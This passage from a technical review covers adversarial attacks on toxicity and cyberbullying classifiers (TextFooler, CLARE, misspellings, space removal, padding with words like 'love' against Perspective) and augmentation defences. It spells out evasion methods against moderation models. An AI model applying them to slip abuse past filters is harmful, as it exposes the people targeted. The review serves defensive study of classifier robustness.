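The antonyms are gone, but "afford" and "BBC" are not synonyms of any word in the first column. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning, the correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe. For Paragram, whose vectors were already trained to reflect similarity, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. Individual annotators averaged 0.78.

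Counter-fitting did not correct an error that matters for insults. People considered "dumb" and "dense" much more similar than the Paragram vectors did. Each word has only one vector for all its meanings, and the vector for "dense" presumably reflects its use for fog and forests more than for stupidity. An augmenter that uses these vectors is therefore unlikely to change "You are dumb" to "You are dense", although an evader might well do so.

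TextAttack includes counter-fitted vectors. The code labels them GloVe, but the file names suggest they are the Paragram version. When a word has no vector, TextAttack returns an empty list of substitutes, so the embedding augmenter can't replace a misspelled insult like "idoit" or a new word that never appeared in the subtitles.

### How many neighbours, and how close

A well-known attack called TextFooler shows the full set of filters that developers can apply to neighbours. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe it step by step:

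1. Take up to 50 nearest neighbours of the chosen word in the counter-fitted vectors, and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Discard any that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, convert the old and new sentences into vectors with a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discard the candidate if the two vectors are not similar enough.
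4. Choose the candidate that does most to mislead the classifier or, if several change its answer, the one that keeps the sentence most similar.

Augmentation without an attack can replace the last step with a random choice. TextAttack's embedding augmenter is simpler still: it takes 50 neighbours and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Its code applies neither of the other two filters, so a developer who wants them has to add them.

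In an example from TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes API*, the embedding augmenter replaced "understand" in "What I cannot create, I do not understand" with "comprehend" and "fathom", which are good substitutes. But it also produced "What I notable create" and "What I cannot creations", both of which a part-of-speech filter should reject. Five of the eleven copies only changed the form of a word, as in "understands" and "understood". The current version of the library makes one copy by default, so the example probably comes from an older version, and its settings may have differed.

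According to Jin and colleagues, taking more neighbours or lowering the similarity threshold gives more varied substitutes but makes the altered sentence less similar to the original. Chiang and Lee's counts suggest that even 30 neighbours is a lot. They looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, with no similarity threshold. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms with the right meaning, 1.01 were synonyms of another meaning, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. None were antonyms, so counter-fitting had worked as intended. The other neighbours, about 27 of the 30, were outside WordNet's lists. Chiang and Lee treat these as mostly unrelated words, but they did not ask people to judge them, and WordNet would not count every reasonable substitute for an insult as a synonym.

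A similarity threshold removes antonyms and random words much better than it removes synonyms with the wrong meaning. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity separates synonyms with the right meaning from bad substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms and about 0.9 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms with the wrong meaning. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, which means that these tend to be closer to the original word than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore leaves mostly copies that only change a word's form, such as "idiot" to "idiots". These copies probably keep the right label, but they teach the classifier little about rewording.

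In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge whether word replacements preserved the meaning of a text. The workers were more likely to judge that they did when the two words had a higher cosine similarity. Earlier work had recommended thresholds of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, but Hauser and colleagues point out that these would also exclude many replacements that the workers accepted. TextAttack's threshold of 0.8 is a compromise, and nobody seems to have chosen it with toxic comments in mind.

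The sentence filter can miss large changes in meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news texts with random common words, the average sentence similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms, so the filter is unlikely to reject a change from "stupid" to "clever".

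Training on imperfect neighbours can still help. Hauser and colleagues retrained BERT on copies of the training texts, replacing the words with the most influence on the model, measured by gradient, with counter-fitted neighbours whose cosine similarity was above 0.5. They favoured distant neighbours, choosing each with a probability proportional to 1 − cosine similarity, so a neighbour at 0.5 was five times as likely as one at 0.9. The TextFooler attack's success rate against the model fell from 85% to 52% on news stories and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews. Accuracy on unaltered text rose or fell by less than 0.3 points.

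These results may not fully apply to toxicity classification. The defence used the same vectors and threshold as the attack, so it prepared the model for exactly the substitutes the attack used. A poor synonym also does less damage in a news story than in a short toxic comment, because a story about sport is still about sport after the program changes an adjective.

### Filling in the blank

WordNet and word vectors supply the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it is in. Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa take the sentence into account because they are trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. A program can hide "idiot" in "Sam, you are an idiot" and use the model's predictions for the gap as substitutes.

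*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang et al., 2020) builds an attack called CLARE on this idea. CLARE can replace a word, insert a new one, such as "highly" in "I highly recommend", or merge two adjacent words into one, such as "New York" into "York". Each candidate must have a high enough probability under the language model, and the new sentence must be similar enough to the original. CLARE then picks the candidate that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

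CLARE's versions were more fluent than TextFooler's. Li and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. The original news stories had a perplexity of 63, compared with 86 for CLARE's versions and 331 for TextFooler's. TextFooler also added 1.43 grammatical errors per text, compared with 0.17 for CLARE. Part of the difference arises because CLARE changed 6% of the words, while TextFooler changed 23%.

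A model that fills in a hidden word can suggest fluent replacements with a different meaning, because it isn't given the original word. In "Sam, you are an ___", "actor" and "angel" fit as well as "idiot" does. Chiang and Lee found that only 0.08 of BERT's top 30 suggestions for a hidden word were synonyms with the right meaning. Leaving the word visible raised this to 0.14. Both lists occasionally included antonyms.

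Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge substitutes from all three sources. The workers rated 100 pairs of words from each of four attacks without context, and another 100 within a short piece of text. The table shows how many they rated above 5 for preserving the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Rated above 5, words alone | Rated above 5, in context |
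|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted neighbours | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 0% | 3% |

Without context, the workers rated WordNet's substitutes about as highly as the counter-fitted neighbours, but in context they rated WordNet's lower. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most WordNet substitutes are synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. The masked models did worst, even though BAE had the strictest sentence filter of the four. None of these figures is high, and errors accumulate when a program replaces several words. If 24% of replacements are acceptable and each is independent of the others, both replacements are acceptable in only about 6% of texts with two.

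TextAttack's CLARE augmenter keeps the three types of edit but does not use the classifier. It uses a small version of RoBERTa and considers up to 50 candidates for each gap. A replacement needs a probability of only 0.0005 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.7, a level that random common words would often reach in Chiang and Lee's test. The augmenter skips the similarity check for texts shorter than 15 words, such as the 13-word comment about Sam, so it could replace "idiot" with "angel". It could also merge "an idiot" into a single word such as "famous", which would remove the insult too.

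### One tweet with five substitutes

Bespalov and colleagues used all three sources of substitutes to alter a tweet about a band's concerts. It originally read "thank god FOB didnt come back doing some ___ arena tour", with a crude adjective in the gap. Their attack, ToxicTrap, chose each substitute because it fooled a classifier, so random augmentation would not necessarily pick the same ones.

| Source | Substitute | Judgement |
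|---|---|---|
| WordNet | stinky | Still contemptuous, though childish |
| 20 neighbours, no part-of-speech filter | bollocks | Still crude, but a noun where the sentence needs an adjective |
| 20 neighbours, with the filter | lousy | The same complaint without the crude word |
| 50 neighbours, with the filter | foul | A similar complaint, less natural than "lousy" |
| Masked language model | wild | Fluent, but no longer a complaint |

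The filter correctly replaced a grammatical error with a good synonym, but "lousy" keeps the adjective's meaning without its crudeness. If the annotators labelled the tweet offensive because of the crude word, the copy may have the wrong label even with the best substitute in the table.

### Token replacement on hate speech data

Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2022), in *Token replacement-based data augmentation methods for hate speech detection*, compared these sources on the Davidson hate speech tweets and on a collection of about 80,000 tweets by Founta and others, from which they removed the spam. In both datasets one class is far larger than the rest, and they used augmentation to enlarge the smaller classes, not to defend against evasion. In the Davidson data, for example, they added copies of the hateful tweets and of those that were neither hateful nor offensive.

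For the embedding methods, they replaced words with their closest neighbours (five for hateful Davidson tweets, three for harmless ones) and set no similarity threshold. They tried Word2Vec, counter-fitted vectors and dependency-based vectors, which learn from grammatically related words instead of adjacent ones. For the masked model, BERT, they hid one word at a time and always started from the original tweet. When they let BERT replace one word after another in the same tweet, the result almost always meant something completely different.

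They then trained a small neural network on each augmented dataset and tested it on unaltered tweets. The table gives its macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each class, averaged over ten runs. The embedding rows show the results when any word except a stop word could be replaced.

| Training data | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets only | 0.646 | 0.570 |
| With unchanged duplicates | 0.733 | 0.638 |
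| WordNet synonyms | 0.733 | 0.646 |
| Word2Vec neighbours | 0.707 | 0.635 |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.712 | 0.623 |
| Dependency-based neighbours | 0.711 | 0.626 |
| Masked BERT | 0.724 | 0.602 |

Every method in the table did better than training on the original data, which Madukwe and colleagues take as evidence for augmentation. But repeating tweets from the smaller classes worked as well as any replacement method on the Davidson data and better than all but WordNet on the Founta data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from balancing the classes, with the new words adding little or nothing to performance on clean text. The new words might still help against evasion, which the study did not test.

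Changing which words to replace made little difference either. Limiting the counter-fitted method to adjectives, adverbs and nouns raised its score to 0.728 on the Davidson tweets and 0.633 on Founta's, still below plain duplication. With Word2Vec, Madukwe and colleagues also tried a method that searches for the best set of words to replace and keeps a copy only if it raises a trained classifier's confidence in the text's class. This scored 0.723 and 0.639. Such a filter probably helps keep labels correct, but it does the opposite of adversarial training because it discards the copies that are harder to classify.

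The study's neighbours for "idiotic" suggest that counter-fitting can make insults milder. Word2Vec gave "stupid", "moronic", "asinine" and "inane", all of which work as insults. The counter-fitted vectors gave "foolish", "silly", "nonsensical" and "unwise", and "your unwise comment" could pass for polite disagreement. Counter-fitting also separates only antonyms that are on its list or that it affects indirectly. In one tweet, the insult was a two-word phrase beginning with "white". Word2Vec changed the colour to "black" and the counter-fitted vectors changed it to "brown", and both changes destroyed the phrase. In another tweet, the counter-fitted vectors replaced "agree" with "unhappy".

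Madukwe and colleagues tested label preservation for WordNet and masked BERT by training a classifier on a small sample of Davidson tweets and gradually replacing the originals with altered copies. The classifier's score fell more with WordNet's copies than with BERT's. They concluded that BERT preserved labels better, but that both methods did well enough. The test can't separate label errors from other defects such as bad grammar, and BERT had an advantage because each of its copies differed from the original by at most one word. They also plotted the classifier's internal vectors and found that most copies lay close to originals of the same class. Like Wei and Zou's plot, theirs doesn't show whether a person would give the copies the same label as the originals.

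## Training on misspelled comments: two studies from 2018 and 2019

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Jigsaw's newly launched Perspective on nine toxic phrases from its demonstration website. They misspelled the insults by doubling or swapping letters, or broke them up with dots or spaces. The original phrases received toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. The phrase with "idiiot", the example that reached the press, scored highest of the nine altered phrases.

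The nine phrases show that evasion was possible, but they don't show how often it would succeed. In Hosseini and colleagues' scenario, the evader keeps trying spellings until the score drops, whereas the service handled toxic words somewhat better when they were misspelled at random. But a spelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an evader could collect such spellings in a dictionary and reuse them.

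Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences without testing them. The first was to train on altered comments, though they doubted that a developer could include every variant of every word. The second was a spelling corrector, which might cause more false alarms. The third was to temporarily block users whose comments repeatedly failed the filter.

### Altering every word

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested the first of these defences on seven hate speech classifiers, which they rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two of the classifiers detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments by counting short strings of characters. The other five take whole words from tweets as input. One is a logistic regression trained on the Davidson tweets. Another is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text one word at a time, trained on about 16,000 tweets labelled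 racist, sexist or neither. The last three are copies of a network called CNN+GRU, each trained on a different collection of tweets.

They altered the hateful test comments in six ways:

- swapping two inner letters in each word of four or more letters
- replacing certain letters with numbers
- adding a space inside each word, apart from function words such as "the"
- removing all the spaces
- appending 10 to 50 common English words
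- appending 10 to 50 words that are common in the harmless training comments

None of these requires a list of toxic words. As a defence, they made an altered copy of every training comment, hateful or not, and added the copies to the originals. They call this adversarial training, but in this report's terms it is augmentation.

*Evading hate-speech detection*, a poster by the same group, summarises a smaller version of the experiment with five models, three datasets and three of the alterations (typos and the two kinds of appended words). Training on similar alterations made the models less susceptible in 12 of 15 tests. The exceptions were CNN+GRU with typos and the word-based logistic regression with both kinds of appended words.

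Training on typos improved the two character-based models' performance on unaltered text. Training on appended common words made the word-based logistic regression perform worse, although the poster doesn't make clear whether this was on unaltered text, altered text or both. The other models did not get markedly worse. Neither the poster nor the paper gives the retrained models' scores on unaltered text, so it is hard to tell how large these effects were.

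In the paper's larger set of 42 tests, the score rose in 35, stayed at zero in three and fell in four. The table shows three of the seven classifiers. Each cell gives the F1 score for the hateful class on altered comments, before and after augmentation.

| Alteration | Character-based logistic regression (0.75 on unaltered text) | LSTM (0.70) | Word-based logistic regression (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
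| Typos | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.42 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Added spaces | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
| Removed spaces | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Common words appended | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| Harmless-class words appended | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.15 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.30 |

Small differences in these figures mean little, because CNN+GRU scored 0.35 in the poster and 0.43 in the paper on the same collection of unaltered tweets.

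The word-based models' recovery from the first four alterations seems to depend on how many forms a word can take. These models treat a misspelling as an unknown word unless that exact spelling occurs in the training data. Replacing letters with numbers gives each word only one new spelling, so the training copies contain it whenever they contain the word, and scores return almost to normal. The typo rule can turn "idiot" into three spellings ("iidot", "idoit" and "ioidt"), and an added space can split it in four places. Scores for these two alterations recover most of the way. Removing the spaces turns each comment into one long word that matches nothing in the training set, so augmentation does not help. The word-based models were therefore probably memorising spellings, and the test misspellings came from the same small set.

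The character-based models lost less to begin with, because most short strings of characters survive a typo. They also recovered fully from removed spaces.

For typos, Gröndahl and colleagues also tried an ordinary spelling corrector. Augmentation scored higher on four of the seven classifiers, in one case by 0.61 to 0.43, and the corrector scored 0.01 higher on the other three. For removed spaces, a program that splits the text back into words is the more promising remedy. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) repeated the space-removal test on tweets from OffensEval, a 2019 competition in detecting offensive language. The winning system, which used BERT and a word splitter, caught slightly more offensive tweets without spaces than with them. A system without a splitter caught 66% of the offensive tweets when they had spaces and none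 when they didn't.

Appended words work differently because they leave the insult unchanged. These classifiers weigh all the words in a comment together, so adding enough pleasantries can outweigh the insult. Augmentation helps by adding the same sort of padding to both hateful and harmless comments, which teaches the model that padding doesn't indicate whether a comment is hateful.

Augmentation failed only for the word-based logistic regression, which padding had barely affected. This classifier sorts the Davidson tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, and everyday words don't make a hateful tweet look like an offensive one. Few of the tweets are hateful, so nearly all the padded copies belonged to the other two classes. Gröndahl and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why augmentation made the results worse. The CNN+GRU model trained on the same tweets, with the offensive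 and inoffensive ones merged into one class, was far more vulnerable. Adding common words cut its score from 0.43 to 0.04, and augmentation raised it to 0.38.

### Repeating the test on Perspective

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested Hosseini and colleagues' nine altered phrases on Perspective. The average score had risen from about 14% to 72%, so Jigsaw had evidently improved the model. Removing spaces and appending the word "love" still brought all nine scores below 40%.

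Wunderlin (2022) repeated that second test in *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*. The combination lowered the average score for the English phrases by 28 points, compared with 61 in 2018, and only one phrase fell below 40%. But the highest altered score was 64%, so a site with a threshold of 70% would have missed all nine phrases.

Nobody outside Jigsaw can check whether training on altered comments caused the improvement. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public record of changes, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Nobody will be able to repeat the tests after the service closes.

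### Noise aimed at toxic words

Kurita and colleagues altered only the words on a list of toxic terms. The list contains the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity in a logistic regression they trained on a separate set of comments.

The list has 50,000 entries, so it includes many ordinary words as well as insults. In the printed examples, the program garbled "just", "this" and "slightly". It also missed some obvious profanities that were not on the list.

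For each listed word in a comment, the program chose one of three operations at random:

- Scrambling keeps the first and last letters in place and shuffles the letters between them in groups of three.
- Homoglyph substitution gives each letter a 20% chance of becoming a similar-looking international character.
- Near-neighbour replacement swaps the word for the closest other word in a vocabulary, measured by the number of single-letter edits between them.

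The last operation turned "hell" into "fell" in one of the paper's examples. The printed cutoff seems to be reversed, because it would have left "hell" unchanged.

The program then added distractors, which are harmless words meant to dilute the toxic ones. It split the comment at a random point and repeated the longest run of words in each part that contained nothing from the list. For example, "Well go to hell" became "well go to to fell". Unlike Gröndahl and colleagues' padding, the extra words came from the comment itself, so they fit its topic and were less conspicuous.

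Kurita and colleagues checked whether altered comments still seemed toxic to people. They took 200 Jigsaw comments, half of them toxic, and asked 10 people to rate 80 comments each. Each comment received two ratings in its original form and two in its altered form, and nobody rated both versions of the same comment. The raters found the original more toxic in 14% of cases, and there was no significant difference between the versions at the 1% level.

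This is reasonable evidence that the alterations didn't remove toxicity on a large scale, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Each version had only two ratings, and a 1% significance level makes a real difference harder to detect than the more usual 5%. Half of the comments were also harmless to start with, so they had little toxicity to lose. If the original seemed worse only among the toxic comments, it did so for 28% of them.

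### What augmentation restored

Kurita and colleagues tested their classifiers on Jigsaw and OffensEval. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes the OffensEval data, which has 14,100 tweets split into 13,240 for training and 860 for testing. "Offensive" covers insults, threats and any profanity, even untargeted. At least two people labelled each tweet. Only 240 of the test tweets are offensive, so missing one lowers recall on the offensive class by about 0.4 percentage points.

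The table shows recall for four models on unaltered text, on text with both letter edits and distractors, and on the same kind of altered text after augmentation. FastText and ELMo are older methods of turning words into vectors, and both can handle unfamiliar spellings.

| Model | Jigsaw: unaltered | Altered | Altered, after augmentation | OffensEval: unaltered | Altered | Altered, after augmentation |
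|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.246 | 0.408 |
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 | 0.633 | 0.350 | 0.540 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.696 | 0.596 | 0.350 | 0.579 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.342 | 0.446 |

On Jigsaw, BERT's recall fell by 0.310 when the text was perturbed, and training on perturbed text restored 0.161, about half of the loss. On OffensEval, the same training restored only about a quarter. BERT caught 173 of the 240 offensive tweets before they were altered, 82 afterwards, and 107 once it had trained on altered tweets. The gain may be smaller because OffensEval has less than a tenth as many training texts as Jigsaw, and therefore far fewer misspellings of each insult.

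Much of ELMo's apparent, almost complete recovery on OffensEval came from flagging more tweets overall. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.843 to 0.725 and recovered only to 0.759. By that measure, none of the four models regained even a third of its loss on OffensEval. AUC gives more support to BERT's recovery on Jigsaw, where it fell from 0.974 to 0.901 and rose to 0.940. That is again about half of the loss, although F1 regained only a fifth of its loss because precision fell.

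The share of the loss that augmentation recovers also depends on the type of noise. When Kurita and colleagues trained and tested BERT on letter edits alone, its recall rose from 0.608 to 0.697 on Jigsaw and from 0.313 to 0.529 on OffensEval. That recovered 29% of the lost recall on Jigsaw and 53% on OffensEval, whereas with combined noise the recovery was larger on Jigsaw. AUC regained roughly a fifth of its loss on both datasets. Distractors alone lowered BERT's recall only slightly on Jigsaw, to 0.882, and augmentation raised it to 0.904. On OffensEval they lowered it to 0.650, and augmentation made no difference.

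BERT did better on Jigsaw when trained and tested on both kinds of noise than when trained and tested on letter edits alone, which is odd because the combined test should be harder. Kurita and colleagues don't explain this. They give one score per setting, so chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason. "About half" and "about a quarter" are best read as rough figures.

Augmentation also lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered comments, from 0.685 to 0.653 on Jigsaw and from 0.730 to 0.685 on OffensEval. Recall on the unaltered OffensEval tweets rose from 0.721 to 0.739, so the drop in F1 came from lower precision, which works out from these figures to 0.74 before augmentation and 0.64 after. The retrained model caught about four more offensive tweets but wrongly flagged about 40 more of the 620 harmless ones. A moderator would probably not accept that trade-off unless evasion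 were common.

Kurita and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to the noise. The paper doesn't specify whether the altered comments were added to the original training comments or replaced them. If they replaced them, a drop in performance on ordinary text would be less surprising.

### A network that restores garbled words

With augmentation, the classifier has to learn during toxicity training that "idoit" means "idiot". Kurita and colleagues' second defence, a contextual denoising autoencoder (CDAE), learns this separately, before any training on toxicity.

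They took ordinary web text and online comments, garbled 70% of the words with their three letter-level operations, hid some of the other words completely, and trained a network to predict the originals. The network builds a vector for each word from its letters, without a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, and then adjusts it to the surrounding words. The toxicity classifier combines the network's internal vectors, which should be similar for "idoit" and "idiot", with fastText vectors, and doesn't receive the corrected text.

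Kurita and colleagues also built an ensemble that averages the toxicity probabilities from BERT and the CDAE classifier. The table compares all three on text with letter edits and distractors.

| Model | Augmentation | Jigsaw recall | Jigsaw AUC | OffensEval recall | OffensEval AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.604 | 0.901 | 0.342 | 0.734 |
| CDAE | No | 0.597 | 0.918 | 0.388 | 0.747 |
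| Ensemble | No | 0.725 | 0.921 | 0.404 | 0.774 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.765 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 0.769 |
| CDAE | Yes | 0.733 | 0.932 | 0.596 | 0.769 |
| Ensemble | Yes | 0.799 | 0.942 | 0.604 | 0.827 |

Without augmentation, the CDAE was only slightly better than BERT, even though it was built to undo exactly these edits. Its recall on Jigsaw was higher than BERT's with letter edits alone (0.642 against 0.608) but lower with distractors alone (0.810 against 0.882). Augmentation also improved the CDAE, so the two defences complement each other to some extent.

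The ensemble had the highest recall and AUC throughout. On Jigsaw without augmentation, it led in recall by 12 points, but its F1 was slightly lower than either model's alone, so it must have flagged more harmless comments. The clearest gain was on OffensEval after augmentation, where AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.827. To use the ensemble, a site would have to run two models on every comment, and Kurita and colleagues don't report how it performs on unaltered text.

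### Does the defender need the evader's word list?

Kurita and colleagues consider the evader's ability to switch easily to a different list of words a major limitation of augmentation. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the same program altered both the training and the test comments, using the same 50,000 words and operations. The defender therefore had perfect knowledge of how the test comments would be altered. A proper test would use different word lists to alter the training and test comments.

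For an insult as common as "idiot", the Jigsaw training set probably contained most of the altered forms that appeared in the test, because the noise methods can produce so few. Scrambling can give "idiot" five new spellings, homoglyphs can give it 31 (each of the five letters has one lookalike and either changes or doesn't), and near-neighbour replacement always picks the same word. That makes at most 37 altered forms, compared with the 285 spellings that are one edit away. The recovery of about half is therefore likely to be near the best this kind of training could do for BERT, and an evader using other methods would probably face a weaker defence.

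Still, the word list may matter less than Kurita and colleagues suggest. A defender who doesn't know which words the evader will alter can alter every word. Gröndahl and colleagues did this, and augmentation restored between a third and seven-eighths of the F1 that their classifiers had lost to typos.

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, also worked without a list. They replaced random letters throughout a set of news comments with lookalikes from a hand-made table, such as "4" for "a". After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, a new Perspective model that takes raw bytes as input fully recovered its performance, with an AUC of 0.860. A subword model reached 0.845, about 0.02 below its score on unaltered text.

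Random noise hits the words that matter to a toxicity score often enough to be useful in training. *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, a 2019 paper on lookalike characters, replaced a tenth of the characters in toxic comments at random, which lowered the toxicity score of about a quarter of the comments. In 55% of those cases, the noise had altered one of 20 offensive words. An evader's list and a defender's list would both include words like these, even if the lists otherwise differed.

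The kind of edit is harder to guess. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) trained models on one kind of noise and tested them on others. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models trained on the same kind of noise as in the test scored best for all eight kinds, by about 2 to 14 points over the next best. For toxic comments with mild noise, the kind used in training hardly mattered, and scores stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. Mild noise may have left enough toxic words intact.

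Kurita and colleagues accept that the CDAE also needs to know the kinds of edit in advance, but they argue that only a limited number keep a word readable. However, the insults that Hosseini and colleagues broke up with dots and spaces in 2017 are still readable, and none of the three operations in Kurita and colleagues' program adds spaces. The program did put a dot inside one profanity in the printed examples, presumably because its vocabulary included that spelling. Neither study let an evader search for spellings that still fool the retrained classifier, as Hosseini and colleagues' evader did with Perspective, or tested the classifier on misspellings collected from real users.

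## Word substitution in cyberbullying detection: a 2022 study

In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022) tested augmentation against edits the defender didn't choose, which neither Gröndahl and colleagues nor Kurita and colleagues had done. Emmery and colleagues substituted words in bullying messages using eight methods, trained a separate classifier on each method's altered copies, and tested every classifier on all eight kinds of altered text.

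The study combined English messages from Ask.fm, MySpace, YouTube and Twitter. Most of the bullying came from Ask.fm, a question-and-answer site popular with young adults. The "bullying" label in the Ask.fm data was broad, and included messages from victims defending themselves and from other people helping them. The combined training set had 4,789 bullying messages and 72,243 others, and the test set had 561 bullying messages and 8,001 others.

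### Choosing words by deleting them

Emmery and colleagues assumed that an evader has no access to the classifier, so they used a different one to decide which words to replace. This was a naive Bayes model, a simple statistical classifier, trained on messages from another site, Formspring, that they used for nothing else. The program deletes each word *t* of a message *D* in turn and records how far the model's raw bullying score *o* (before conversion to a probability) falls:

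$$\text{omission score}(t) = o(D) - o(D_{\setminus t})$$

Suppose "Sam, you are an idiot" scores 2.0, and the score falls to −0.5 without "idiot" and to 1.9 without "Sam". The omission scores are the sizes of these drops, 2.5 and 0.1, so the program replaces "idiot" first. It ignores words with an omission score below 0.005, which left one to three words per message, on average, eligible for replacement.

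Bespalov and colleagues' attack ranks words in a similar way, but it queries the target classifier and keeps the substitutes that fool it. Emmery and colleagues didn't use the classifier under test to make substitutions, and they didn't choose substitutes based on whether they fooled that classifier or the model that selected the words. In two of the eight methods, marked "+" below, a BERT model trained on Jigsaw comments selected the words instead of naive Bayes.

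### From chosen words to copies

Six of the methods ask a language model for substitutes. Masked BERT and BART, a related model, fill in the blank without access to the original word. Dropout BERT gets a damaged version of the word instead, with about 20% of the numbers in its vector set to zero, which should keep the suggestions closer to the original. It then ranks the candidates by

$$\mathrm{SIM}(D,D';t)=\sum_i \alpha_{i,t}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{h}(D_i),\mathbf{h}(D'_i)\big)$$

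where **h** is the model's internal vector for the word at position *i*, before and after the replacement, and α measures how strongly the model connects that position with the replaced word. A candidate ranks high if it leaves the vectors of the whole message nearly unchanged. Hate BERT works the same way but uses a version of BERT retrained on abusive text.

Dropout BERT struggles with insults that are missing from BERT's vocabulary, and Emmery and colleagues call unknown words "problematically common" in cyberbullying. In one printed example, the program replaced "stupid" with "silly", "dumb", "foolish", "useless" and "ignorant", which all fit. The same message contained "dweeb", which BERT splits into three pieces, so there was no single vector to apply dropout to. The program blanks such words completely, and its substitutes for "dweeb" included "idiot" but also "baby", "dog" and "teenager",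 which is hardly an insult.

The program makes up to five copies of each message and replaces all the chosen words at once. With the language models, this took two to three hours per method on one graphics card.

The other two methods, GPT-2 and EDA, were included for comparison. GPT-2, a text generator, was given the start of a bullying message and generated a continuation of up to 70 tokens. This text was new and not always abusive. Emmery and colleagues describe EDA's insertions, swaps and deletions as edits to characters instead of words, so it isn't certain which version they ran.

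The copies raised the number of bullying messages in the training set from 4,789 to 28,148, almost five copies per original. The other messages got no copies, so the share of bullying messages in the training set rose from 6% to 28%.

### Training in two stages

The BERT classifier first trained for ten passes on the original messages, then for two more on the originals and the copies together. When Emmery and colleagues mixed the copies in from the start, augmentation was ineffective for every model they tried. They mention this only in a footnote, without scores or an explanation. Memorisation may be part of the reason, since ten passes over the mixed set would show the classifier each bullying message or a near copy of it almost 60 times, compared with about 22 times in the two-stage version.

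The two-stage method follows *Data Augmentation for BERT Fine-Tuning in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2019), in which Yang, Xie and colleagues trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia. On one English dataset, BERT answered 50.2% of questions exactly right when trained on the original data first and the added data second, 47.4% in the reverse order, and 45.7% with all the data mixed. The advantage was smaller on two other datasets, and mixing did better on a fourth, which was in Chinese.

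Yang and colleagues recommend ending training with the data most like the data the model will be used on. Emmery and colleagues ended with the copies rather than the originals, which follows this advice for altered messages but not for ordinary ones, so this order may have reduced performance on unaltered text. Their unaugmented classifier also skipped the last two training passes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the copies from that of longer training.

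### What the classifiers gained and lost

Without augmentation, the BERT classifier caught about 301 of the 561 bullying messages among the original test messages, a recall of 0.537. That is a weak starting point, and newer models may offer a better one. In *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025), large language models outperformed most dedicated classifiers.

Average recall across the eight altered test sets was 0.399. The true drop may be larger, because the altered test data probably included the 561 original bullying texts. It contained 3,283 bullying texts, more than five for each original. A simpler linear classifier lost more recall than BERT did. Emmery and colleagues say this is partly because many of the substitutes came from the same BERT model they had trained as the classifier.

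The table's second column gives the unaugmented classifier's recall on texts altered by each method. The third column gives the rise in recall on those texts after training on copies altered by the same method, and the fourth gives the average rise across the other seven sets. The last column gives F1 on unaltered messages.

| Method | Recall before augmentation | Gain, same method | Mean gain, other methods | F1, unaltered messages |
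|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | – | – | 0.563 |
| EDA | 0.498 | 0.270 | −0.018 | 0.553 |
| Masked BERT | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.158 | 0.538 |
| Dropout BERT | 0.421 | 0.183 | 0.138 | 0.546 |
| Dropout BERT+ | 0.362 | 0.301 | 0.116 | 0.523 |
| Hate BERT | 0.444 | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.562 |
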